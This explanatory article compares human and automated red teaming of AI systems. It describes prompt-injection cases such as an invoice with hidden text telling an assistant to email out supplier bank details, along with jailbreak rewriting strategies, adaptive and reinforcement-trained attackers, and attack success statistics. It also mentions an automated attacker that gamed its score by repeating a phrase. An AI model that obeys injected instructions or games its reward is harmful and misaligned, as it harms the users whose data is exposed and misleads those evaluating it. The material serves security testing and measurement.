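# Human direction and automated scanning in AI security audits

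## What a security audit is, and where people and software enter it

A security audit examines a computer system for weaknesses within a set scope. It ends in a report that describes each weakness, rates its severity and recommends a fix. For decades, auditors have used software mostly to search for known flaws and have made the judgments themselves. Companies now sell products that contain AI models, and those products need auditing too. AI models can also do some of the auditor's work, such as reading code, composing attacks and writing up the results, which raises the question of how much of an audit still depends on a person.

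Most security audits combine automated scanning with human direction. *Automated scanning* is testing in which software chooses and runs the tests without a person deciding each step. The software may follow fixed rules or use an AI model to choose. *Human direction* is what people supply to guide a test: the target, the type of attacker to consider, the method to try, the property that must hold, or the lead to follow next.

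### Scans, penetration tests, red-team exercises and audits

The usual reference for the older practice is *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sets out the techniques that testers use and the order in which they use them. It is still the current edition, as NIST's list of publications from August to November 2026 contains no new one.

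A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker could use. In a *vulnerability scan*, a program works out which operating system and applications a machine runs and looks them up in a database of known vulnerabilities. It may also send the machine test patterns and compare the responses with the signatures of known flaws. Scanning is quick and good at catching missing patches, outdated versions and careless settings. It mostly finds what Scarfone and colleagues call surface vulnerabilities, weaknesses that exist independently of any others.

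In a *penetration test*, testers attack the system and prove that a vulnerability exists by exploiting it, whereas a scanner checks only whether one may exist. In most penetration tests, the testers look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. The work takes skill and can disable the system under test, so Scarfone and colleagues think one penetration test a year may be enough, with regular scans in between.

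In a *red-team exercise*, the testers act as an attacker with a goal, and they also test how the defenders react. NIST's glossary defines a red team as an authorised group of people who emulate an adversary to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. The 2008 handbook describes a similar exercise, covert testing, which senior management approves and the IT staff do not know about. Covert testers do not try to list every weakness and normally get in through the most rudimentary ones, so a red team's report of one way in does not show that there are no others.

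AI researchers use the phrase "red teaming" more loosely. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply it to almost any adversarial probing of a generative AI system, including *jailbreaking*, or getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They observe that such work used to produce descriptions of weaknesses but now often produces an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a person or program judged successful.

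"Audit" is the broadest of these words. NIST defines a *security audit* strictly, as an independent review of a system's records and activities to check whether its controls are adequate and its operators follow policy. An auditor could finish such a review without attacking anything. Security firms also use the word for a hands-on search for weaknesses in a product, which may include a scan, a penetration test and a reading of the source code.

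### The stages of an audit

A hands-on audit of this kind starts by defining the scope and threat model. The next steps are to search for vulnerabilities, confirm them, judge their exploitability and impact, report them, and fix them. Older tools were used mostly for the middle steps.

People set the *scope* by naming the systems that testers may touch, the systems they must leave alone (Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database) and the actions they must not take. If part of the network belongs to another company, that company usually has to consent in writing. Discovery software can help by listing the machines on a network, though it misses any that are switched off or behind a firewall.

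A *threat model* states who the attacker is, what they start with and what they want. Testers who play an outsider may get only a range of network addresses. Testers who play a malicious insider get an ordinary employee's account and try to gain an administrator's privileges. A server that resists the outsider well can still be vulnerable to the insider, so a result means little unless the reader knows which attacker the testers played. The only threat model in older tools was the set of assumptions in their signature lists.

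Automation took over the *search* for weaknesses early. Besides scanners, there are two families of tools. *Static analysis* reads a program's code without running it and flags patterns that often indicate a weakness. *Fuzzing* runs the program, feeds it enormous numbers of malformed inputs and checks for crashes. Human testers also read code, follow hunches and try odd combinations. They can find new or obscure vulnerabilities that a scanner misses, but they are much slower.

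Each of these tools misses some flaws. A scanner cannot detect a flaw that is missing from its database. Source code analysis misses installation mistakes and defects in the connections between components. A fuzzer detects crashes, but it misses a well-formed reply that shows one customer another customer's records, unless someone has set it to check for this.

The search produces *candidate findings*, which are suspected weaknesses that nobody has yet confirmed. Some are *false positives*, meaning the reported weakness does not exist or cannot occur. *Confirmation* separates these from the real weaknesses. Scarfone and colleagues warn that scanners can have a high false positive rate, and recommend that someone with expertise in networks and operating systems interpret the output. Comparing the results with those of a second scanner is a fast but weak check, because similar tools can make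 the same mistake. Examining the system by hand takes longer but is generally more accurate.

The most convincing confirmation of a weakness is a *proof of concept*, a small demonstration that it can be exploited, such as a script that reads a file it should have no access to. Fuzzers come closest to producing one themselves, because an input that crashed the program once will usually crash it again. But a crash alone doesn't show that an attacker could get in.

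A real weakness may still matter very little. *Exploitability* is whether, and how easily, a realistic attacker could use it in the system as deployed. *Impact* is the harm that would follow. Auditors combine the two into a *severity*, often a word on a scale from low to critical, sometimes using a published scoring scheme. Scanners also assign severities, but Scarfone and colleagues tell assessors not to simply accept them. In their example, a scanner might label a file server a moderate risk because it sends passwords over the network unencrypted. If the company uses the server only to hand out public files that require no password, the actual risk is probably much lower. A scanner may also understate the risk by rating each of several weaknesses as low when together they let an attacker in.

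Scanners could always print a *report* listing each affected machine, its vulnerabilities and a suggested remedy. People added an explanation of the cause. If one machine lacks a patch, the remedy is to install it, but if forty machines lack it, the process for installing patches has probably failed, and a list of forty findings does not make that obvious. People also wrote for different readers, since a manager and a network engineer need different information from the same result.

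When many reports arrive, somebody has to do *triage*, which means sorting them by whether they are valid, duplicated or urgent. This happens with a *bug bounty*, where a company offers money to outsiders who report weaknesses in its products and then has to read everything they send.

The system's owner is responsible for the *fix*. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that the owner's staff test each change on a copy of the system, get a manager's approval, apply the change and verify that it took effect. In 2008, some scanners could already repair faulty settings automatically on the machine they were examining.

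### AI as the target and AI as the tester

"AI penetration testing" can mean a test of an AI product or a test that an AI model carries out, and vendors sell both. Help Net Security's *NetSPI pairs AI pentesting with expert-validated security findings* (2026) describes a security company with one service that looks for weaknesses in customers' AI models and applications, and another in which human experts check what AI testing tools have reported. NIST's December 2025 draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity also treats securing AI systems and using AI for defence as separate areas, with a third for attackers who use AI, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*.

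Audit results need to be read differently depending on whether AI is the auditor or the system being audited. A model that finds memory errors in an ordinary software library has shown skill at reading code. That is little evidence of how easily somebody could trick an AI assistant into leaking email, or of how well the same model could carry out the trick. AI can also fill both roles in one audit, when one model attacks a product built on another.

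An AI target is often an *agent* rather than a bare model that only answers questions. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, acting and reacting to results until a task ends. The code around the model, which gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks, is the *harness*. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) similarly describes an agent as typically consisting of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. (The document uses the term "SI agents", for super intelligence. A recent executive order tells US agencies to use that term for AI in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) An auditor of an agent has to examine both the model and the harness. A model that tends to avoid risky actions may still be able to delete files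 if its harness has weak checks, while a model that is easily tricked may do no harm if its harness only lets it read.

*Prompt injection* is the attack that sets agents apart from older software. An attacker places text in what an AI system reads, and the system follows the attacker's aim instead of its user's. This works because a model takes in its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of language and can mistake one for the other. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* describes a self-spreading injection from NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks on AI, in which a model reads an email containing instructions to send malicious emails to everyone in the user's contact list. In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents.

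An agent that falls for a prompt injection is following an attacker's instructions, so its actions are not a "control incident" as the US agencies define it. The agencies reserve that term for significant actions that nobody instructed, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that they count actions produced by a prompt injection as instructed.

An AI system used as the tester has the same parts as one being tested, but does a different job. The harness might give the model a copy of the source code, a browser, an older scanner to run and a file for notes. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) lists the usual complaints about manual red teaming: it is slow and expensive, its quality varies, and it cannot keep up with systems that change often. An AI tester can use one result to decide what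 to try next, which a scanner with a fixed signature list cannot do. It also reads text written by strangers, so it is itself vulnerable to prompt injection.

### An example: the invoice assistant

Suppose a company gives its accounts department an AI assistant that reads incoming invoices and the department's email, answers questions about them, and can send messages without approval. An invoice arrives with a line at the bottom in type so small and pale that no clerk notices it. The line is an instruction for any software reading the page to send the company's supplier list, including bank details, to an outside address.

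A conventional vulnerability scan of this setup might report that the server uses an outdated program for opening PDF files. It would not flag the invoice, because the scanner's database holds signatures of known flaws in known programs, and the hidden line in the invoice is ordinary text.

A scanner built for AI products would get closer by giving the assistant test invoices with planted instructions and recording what happened. Suppose it reports a high-severity prompt injection weakness, with 6 successes in 20 attempts. The company now knows much more than before, but an auditor still has a good deal to settle.

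The scanner's results depend on what it counted as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a person, a simple text-matching rule or another AI model can judge whether an attack succeeded. A rule that looks for the word "sent" in the assistant's reply would count a run in which the assistant said it had sent an email but the mail server refused it. The rule would also miss a run in which the assistant sent the list without mentioning it. The auditor can check the log of outgoing mail if the scope of the audit allows it.

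If the assistant opens any attachment sent to the accounts address, anyone can attack it, but if it opens only invoices from approved suppliers, the attacker first has to break into a supplier or become one. The harm depends on how much the assistant can read, which might be this month's invoices or ten years of correspondence. A second finding could make the first more serious, for instance that the filter that stops staff from emailing bank details does not apply to the assistant's messages. Either finding might look tolerable alone, but together they let an attacker get the supplier list out of the company.

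Someone also has to specify what the assistant must never do. The assistant is supposed to write to suppliers about disputed invoices, but sending the supplier list to an unknown address would be a breach, and a scanner registers both as sent messages. The company could set a rule that nothing written in an invoice may determine who receives a message. A human or automated auditor can then test whether the assistant follows that rule.

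Recommending a fix also takes human judgment. The company could strip hidden text from invoices, which would stop this attack but not one that puts the same instruction in visible text. It could have a clerk approve every outgoing message, which works as long as the clerk reads them. Or it could stop the assistant from sending anything, which would close the route permanently but remove much of the reason for having the assistant. Scarfone and colleagues ask organisations to weigh each remedy against what the system is for, and in this case only the accounts department knows how many messages the assistant sends in a day and how many a clerk could realistically check.

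## How automated testing of AI models works

An automated test of an AI model needs one part to produce attacks and another to decide whether each attack worked. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, a tutorial from the security company NVISO, describes the usual set-up of three language models: an *adversarial* model writes an attack, the *target* answers it, and a *grader* decides whether the target passed. Tools differ mainly in how they use the target's answers. The simplest don't use them to choose the next attack, while the most elaborate train on many of them.

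### Fixed prompts with rewriting strategies

The simplest tools start from a library of attack prompts, sorted by the weakness each tests for. The tool sends a prompt unchanged or rewrites it first, for instance by translating it or placing it in a story. According to Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, rewriting helps because most safety training uses English text in ordinary formatting, so a model that refuses a request in one form may comply with it in another.

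NVISO's tutorial uses a tool called Promptfoo, which uses an adversarial model to write prompts suited to the application. The tester built a deliberately weak chatbot that could look up the weather, fetch company documents and send email. Ordinary users were supposed to get only the weather. The application told the model what each user was allowed to do, but no code enforced those limits, so any user whose prompt got the model to fetch a document would receive it. The tester chose this target, decided to look for failures of access control, and picked three sets of prompts to test for them.

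Promptfoo reported that the chatbot passed 93.33% of the tests. The tester then read the answers and found one failure that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. Since one failure changed the rate by 6.67 points, the run had 15 tests, and the grader caught one of the two failures. The tester then switched on a strategy that revises a failed prompt and tries again. The pass rate after review was 73.3%, or four failures in 15. With so few tests, the two extra failures could easily be due to chance.

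*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls an attacker *static* if it chooses all its messages before the conversation starts, even if there are several. A static attacker can't change course when the target model refuses. It also carries on after the target has complied, which wastes messages and may push the target back into refusing.

### Attackers that adapt over several turns

Given a goal, an *interactive* attacker reads the conversation so far and writes the next message, and a judge model scores the target's reply. This repeats until the judge reports a success or the conversation reaches its turn limit. A person chooses the attacker model and sets the goal, the turn limit and the definition of success.

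The choice of attacker model affects the result, because some models refuse to write attacks. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a small study of multi-turn attacks, the attacker model refused to write 3 of its 10 possible attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini's resistance in that test was partly due to the attacker's refusals.

A judge inside the loop can also inflate the results. Feng and colleagues point out that a judge model may score the same reply differently between runs, even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. The loop stops as soon as the judge accepts a reply, so it tends to stop on the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of refusals and its mistakes are independent, a target that refuses ten times in a row still has about a 40% chance of a recorded failure. The error remains in the final figures if the same judge also gives the final verdict. Feng and colleagues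 trained an *autonomous* attacker, which decides when to stop, and had separate judges score the last reply.

Some targets give more unsafe answers over a long conversation, while others become more cautious. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical AI safety, used the same attacker model against two targets. GPT-4.1-mini gave an unsafe answer to 34.8% of the first messages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. By the fourth turn, the rates were 78.8% for GPT-4.1-mini and 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attacks were not especially sophisticated, and about half of the attacker's second messages only restated the request.

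An average over many attacks may also hide a single effective technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get an AI agent to make unauthorized payments. Attacks built around forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn tests and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn tests. Success rates for five other categories of attack barely changed between the two settings. The study recommends reporting success rates by technique, because a single multi-turn figure would have made a weakness to forged receipts look like a general weakness to long conversations.

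### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The attackers described so far are mostly ordinary models following instructions. A developer can also use *reinforcement learning* to train a model to attack. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained this way to target the agent that reads web pages, clicks and types for the user in OpenAI's Atlas browser.

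The attacker drafts a prompt injection and submits it to a simulator, which simulates how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise its draft, and repeats this several times before choosing a final version. The record gives the attacker much more information than a pass or fail result would, which is particularly useful when the attack has to steer the agent through a long task. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

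OpenAI reports that the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it used strategies absent from OpenAI's human red-team campaign and from outside reports. The post doesn't give success rates or the size of the human campaign, so it is hard to judge how much of this came from the method and how much from computing power. The attacker also saw the target's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. This setup suits a developer looking for weaknesses to fix, but an outside auditor could not run the same test, and the attacker's success rate would overstate what an outsider could do.

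Someone still has to define the outcome that earns the reward. This is harder for prompt injection than for jailbreaking, because an attacker might want the agent to do almost anything. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that no single grader covers such varied goals. The study used a language model to generate the goals and write separate grading rules for each. A person using this method checks the rules instead of writing them. The study also rewarded the attacker for attacks unlike its earlier ones, which made the attacks much more varied and only slightly less effective.

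Training can also fail. When Feng and colleagues rewarded their attacker only for successful attacks, within one or two training updates it either always stopped after one message or never stopped before the limit. They had to teach it separately when to stop, using labelled examples of success and failure. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that OpenAI has since developed GPT-Red, an attacker that trains against defending models while they train against it.

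A target may still be unsafe even if a trained attacker finds nothing. OpenAI expects prompt injection to remain a problem for years and says the nature of these attacks makes firm guarantees difficult.

### Agents that assemble the whole test

With all these methods, the operator still has to choose the attacks, connect them to the target, set up the graders and interpret the output. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode built an agent to do this. The operator types a goal in plain language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of rewriting a prompt and 130 *scorers*, which are programs that grade the target's replies. It then writes and runs a script, collects the results and files a report. The operator can follow up with an instruction such as "try a different attack", and the agent keeps track of what it has already tried.

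Dheekonda and colleagues tested an automated agent on Llama Scout, a model from Meta, with 68 harmful goals. The agent ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours, without anyone writing code. People supplied the target and the goals, which came from Dreadnode's own dataset, and could overrule the scorers afterwards. The researchers leave it to people to decide what to probe, how to interpret the findings and how much risk to accept.

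The "weeks" in the paper's subtitle, *From Weeks to Hours*, are an estimate of how long manual work takes. Dheekonda and colleagues did not time a human team on the same goals or compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They acknowledge that the agent can misread a goal or pick a poor method, and that no catalogue of attacks is complete. In the Llama Scout test, the model Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the results, so any blind spot it had would have affected both.

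### What an attack success rate counts

The main result of the Llama Scout test was an attack success rate of 85%. What that means depends on the unit of counting. There are two common versions:

- *Per attempt*: the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts.
- *Per scenario*: the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt divided by the number of all scenarios. A scenario is one attacker's goal in one setting, such as getting the invoice assistant to send out the supplier list.

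The per-scenario rate rises with the number of tries. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and over a 99% chance in 500. The invoice assistant fell for 6 of 20 attempts, a rate of 30%, so an attacker who sent ten such invoices would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

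The formula assumes that the tries are independent. They nearly are when each try repeats the same prompt in a fresh conversation and the target's answers vary. A target that always gives the same answer will fail every time or never. In a real attack, the company might also block the sender after a few strange invoices, so later tries would depend on earlier ones.

Two systems can have the same success rate per attempt and very different rates per scenario. Suppose testers try ten scenarios ten times each. One system has a general weakness, so every attempt has a 10% chance of success, and about 65% of the scenarios will succeed at least once. The other has a single flaw, so one scenario succeeds every time and the other nine never do. Its rate per attempt is also 10%, but its rate per scenario stays at 10% however many more attempts the testers make.

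The 85% for Llama Scout matches 573 findings from 674 attacks. But Dheekonda and colleagues class only 401 of those attacks, or 59.5%, as full jailbreaks. Another 20 ended in partial compliance and 253 in refusal. Full jailbreaks and partial compliance account for only 421 of the findings. The remaining 152 match the number rated "low" in severity, so the 85% probably includes attacks that the model refused. If each jailbreak came from one successful trial, only about 5% of the 7,727 trials succeeded. The paper also gives rates of 96% to 100% for each of the three attack methods. Those rates can't average 85%, so they must measure something else, perhaps the share of goals that each method achieved at least once.

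### When two success rates can be compared

Buyers and developers mostly want success rates to compare systems or to see whether a fix has worked. Chouldechova and colleagues argued in January 2026 that many such comparisons are unsound. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, like a survival rate in a drug trial. They argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and measure those quantities accurately.

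One study compared two jailbreaking methods and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the apparently better method, the researchers drew 392 responses to each harmful request, using 49 settings of the target model, and picked the most promising one. For the other method, they drew a single response. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 draws.

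Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of that study on two Llama 2 models. Except at the most random settings, changing the settings hardly affected the success rate of a single response, which stayed near 20%. Most of the gain came from drawing many responses and counting only the best. They also sent one of the models 160 unmodified harmful requests, 50 times each, at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaking methods on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who claims a new method works should at least show that it beats repeating the unmodified request.

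Even when tests count successes the same way, their prompts may not test what they are meant to. One widely used set has ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying with one would clearly break the rules, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such a set may only show that the model answers reasonable questions.

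The judge can also distort a comparison between two systems. Suppose attacks on each system succeed half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of the replies from each correctly. For the first system, it detects 76% of the real successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16%, or 46%. For the second, it detects 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The two systems are equally safe but appear 14 points apart, and a larger sample would not remove the gap. This happens because one system's style of answer is harder for the judge to classify, not because an attack fooled the judge on purpose.

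To make success rates comparable, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating what the test measures in a *probabilistic threat model*, which specifies what counts as success, the range of goals the attacker might have, and the attacker's knowledge and resources. Testers should then count in the same way for every system, check that the prompts ask for something harmful, and report the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack method. People have to do most of this before the test ends, because the logs are rarely detailed enough to recompute a rate later. Srivastava and colleagues add that a success rate describes a single session and may not be reproducible, so an auditor who needs a benchmark should average several runs.

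### Cisco's comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks

One of the larger recent comparisons comes from the networking company Cisco. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, published in May, tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received the same number of single-turn prompts, 2,006, for a total of 30,090. The multi-turn part had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. These are the success rates for nine of the models, ordered by multi-turn rate:

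| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

The models ranked very differently in the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the twelfth-lowest attack success rate in the single-turn test but the lowest in the multi-turn test. GPT-5.4 was almost level with the leader in the single-turn test and came tenth in the multi-turn test. Gemini 3 Pro dropped to second from last, behind several models that had done much worse in the single-turn test. A company choosing between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova 2 Lite on single-turn results alone would have picked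 Gemini 3 Pro, which failed more than twice as often as Nova 2 Lite in the multi-turn test.

Some of the smaller differences mean little. If each model faced the average of about 466 multi-turn attacks, Cisco's formula gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points for Nova 2 Lite and 2.9 for Claude Opus 4.5, so either could really be first. The true margins are probably wider, because the formula treats every attack as independent, but each conversation contained about five attacks on average.

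The single-turn rate counts prompts and the multi-turn rate counts attacks within conversations, so by Chouldechova and colleagues' standard the gap between a model's two rates does not cleanly measure anything. The gap therefore does not show that conversation made the Nova models safer. Comparing models within one column is more reliable. The study's best comparison is between Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and with it off, because nothing else about the model or test changed. Turning reasoning on halved the multi-turn rate.

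Conley and Chang list further limits. Cisco's team chose the prompts partly because they tended to work, so the rates do not predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The analysis relied on existing labels of success without rechecking them. The models had none of the filters and instructions a finished product would have. Much of the test concerned content such as hate speech and profanity, so it gives the owner of an invoice assistant little evidence about whether the assistant would leak bank details.

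Developers have since released newer models, which Cisco adds to a public leaderboard as they appear. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that the leaderboard's overall score gives equal weight to single-turn and multi-turn resistance. On the May figures, that formula would put Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite within a point of each other even though their weaknesses are nearly opposite, so it is better to look at the two scores separately.

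*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, measures the cost of attacks instead of their success rate. FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into parts and used software to recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated what an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. The cheapest one for Grok 4.5 cost $24. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

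Reporting a price accounts for the attacker's budget, which a success rate alone leaves out. The price still depends on who is attacking. FAR.AI bases its figures on an attacker who runs the software with little effort, and for some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

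## Human and automated attackers on the same AI systems

Automated attackers did better than people in two of four comparisons from 2025 and 2026, and people did better in one. In the fourth, a lone researcher broke a product that had just withstood 720 test attacks. All four involved attacks on AI systems, so none measures how well AI tools find flaws in ordinary software.

### Typing by hand and using scripts

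Dreadnode, the company whose agent attacked Llama Scout, also runs Crucible, a free site where people practise attacking chatbots. In a typical challenge, the user has to make a chatbot reveal a secret it has been instructed to keep. Users can type into a chat window or send messages from a program, using sample code from the site. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

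Only 2% of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on. Those who used any automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. The site checked each solution, so a judge model's errors don't affect these figures.

It is less certain who used automation, because Mulla and colleagues inferred this from behaviour. They first counted sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A trained classifier and two language models then helped sort the less obvious sessions. The researchers think they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

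Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8, so the "automated" label partly reflects persistence. Someone who lost interest after three messages counts as a manual failure, but few people would write a script and then stop it after three messages.

The choice of challenges does not seem to explain the gap. Weighting the paper's manual success rates for each challenge by how many people automated it gives about 48%, almost the same as the overall manual rate. So automation's advantage probably comes from the extra attempts, the skill and patience of people who write scripts, or both. The data can't separate these explanations because users chose whether to automate.

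Few users automated their attacks. Mulla and colleagues put the share at 5.2% of users, although the figure better fits pairings of a user with a challenge (347 of about 6,600). Users succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 pairings where they relied on automation alone, and in 63.1% of the 187 where they also worked by hand. The researchers still recommend combining the two, with people finding promising ideas and software trying variations. The mixed group's lower success rate is weak evidence against that advice, since some users presumably wrote a script only after failing by hand, which would leave that group with more of the hard cases.

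Successful manual attacks were faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. The paper calls this 5.2 times faster, but those medians differ by a factor of almost eight. Mulla and colleagues credit human intuition, especially on creative tasks. They also warn that people rarely automate a challenge they can solve in a few minutes, and that a script that succeeds very quickly may look like manual work. The times were also measured from the first message to the solution, including breaks, so they would include any time spent writing a script after a few attempts by hand.

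People still had to set up the scripts, so Crucible compares people working by hand with people using scripts. Its results are a good reason for testers to automate repetitive attempts, but they are not evidence that the scripts could have worked without a tester.

### A paid contest and an automated search

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested them with fixed lists of known attacks or with weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defence, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks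 to 96% with adaptive ones.

One of the automated attacks was a search program. A language model wrote variations on earlier attempts, the program tried them on the target, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10. The program kept a varied set of high-scoring candidates and repeated the cycle, using up to 800 queries in total. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both the search program and the contestants attacked agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, and they shared 29 scenarios.

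The search broke 69% of those 29 scenarios, and the contestants together broke all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any contestant broke it, which gives a large group a big advantage, just as many tries help a single attacker. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search got a single run. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would have helped the search significantly, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

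Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. For a company choosing between one hired tester and one program, this comparison is more relevant than the 100%, though three people are a very small sample. The three contestants also put more effort into some scenarios than others, possibly because the contest paid $200 for the shortest working attack on each challenge, which rewarded polishing attacks on scenarios they had already broken.

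The contestants and the search program also had different information. The organisers hid the models' names from contestants and did not tell them that a defence might be present, but contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. When the defence was a filter, the search program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt.

The search's results depended heavily on the target model. On a larger set of AgentDojo tasks, it broke 71% to 100% of the scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defence, and 47% to 81% with GPT-5 Mini. A different mix of models in the 29 shared scenarios could therefore have raised or lowered the 69% considerably.

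People also did much of the work on the automated side. The researchers picked the attack most likely to beat each defence, edited the search model's instructions and checked the successful attacks by hand. They had to check because another of their automated attackers, trained by reinforcement learning, had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, from which the researchers learned nothing about the defence.

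The study is good evidence that in October 2025 a company relying only on this kind of search would have missed weaknesses that people could find. It doesn't show that a typical tester would have found them.

### GPT-Red and the prompt-injection arena

OpenAI's comparison uses human attacks from a contest that the security company Gray Swan held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 prompt injection attempts across 13 models and 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, about 3%.

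To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but concealed it in only about half of those, so its attack success rate was 8.5%, the highest of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, but contestants still attacked it successfully at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

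GPT-Red and its defending models trained against each other, a method known as *self-play*. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a cycle that goes roughly like this:

1. The training program picks a defending model, an ordinary task for it, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as an email or a web page. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send out private data.
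2. The attacker tests and revises an attack on the defender, much as OpenAI's earlier attacker did with the Atlas browser agent, and submits a final version.
3. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something an outsider could not reach. A rejected attack earns no reward.
4. The defender meets the final attack in the middle of its task. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
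5. Training adjusts both models, and the cycle starts again.

As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent commercial models.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* announcement (July 2026) reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of Gray Swan's arena, compared with 13% for humans. GPT-Red had trained on other scenarios and goals, so it had not simply memorised these.

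The 13% is lower than the contestants' success rate as a group. Opus 4.5 had the lowest share of scenarios broken at least once, 35%, so GPT-5.1's must have been at least that high, though GPT-5.1 joined only for the last wave of the contest. Wallace and colleagues describe taking test cases that each contained a contestant's attack, removing the attack and having a model write a new one. The 13% therefore appears to be the success rate of individual human attacks, some of which contestants may have written for other models. GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks on the target before submitting them.

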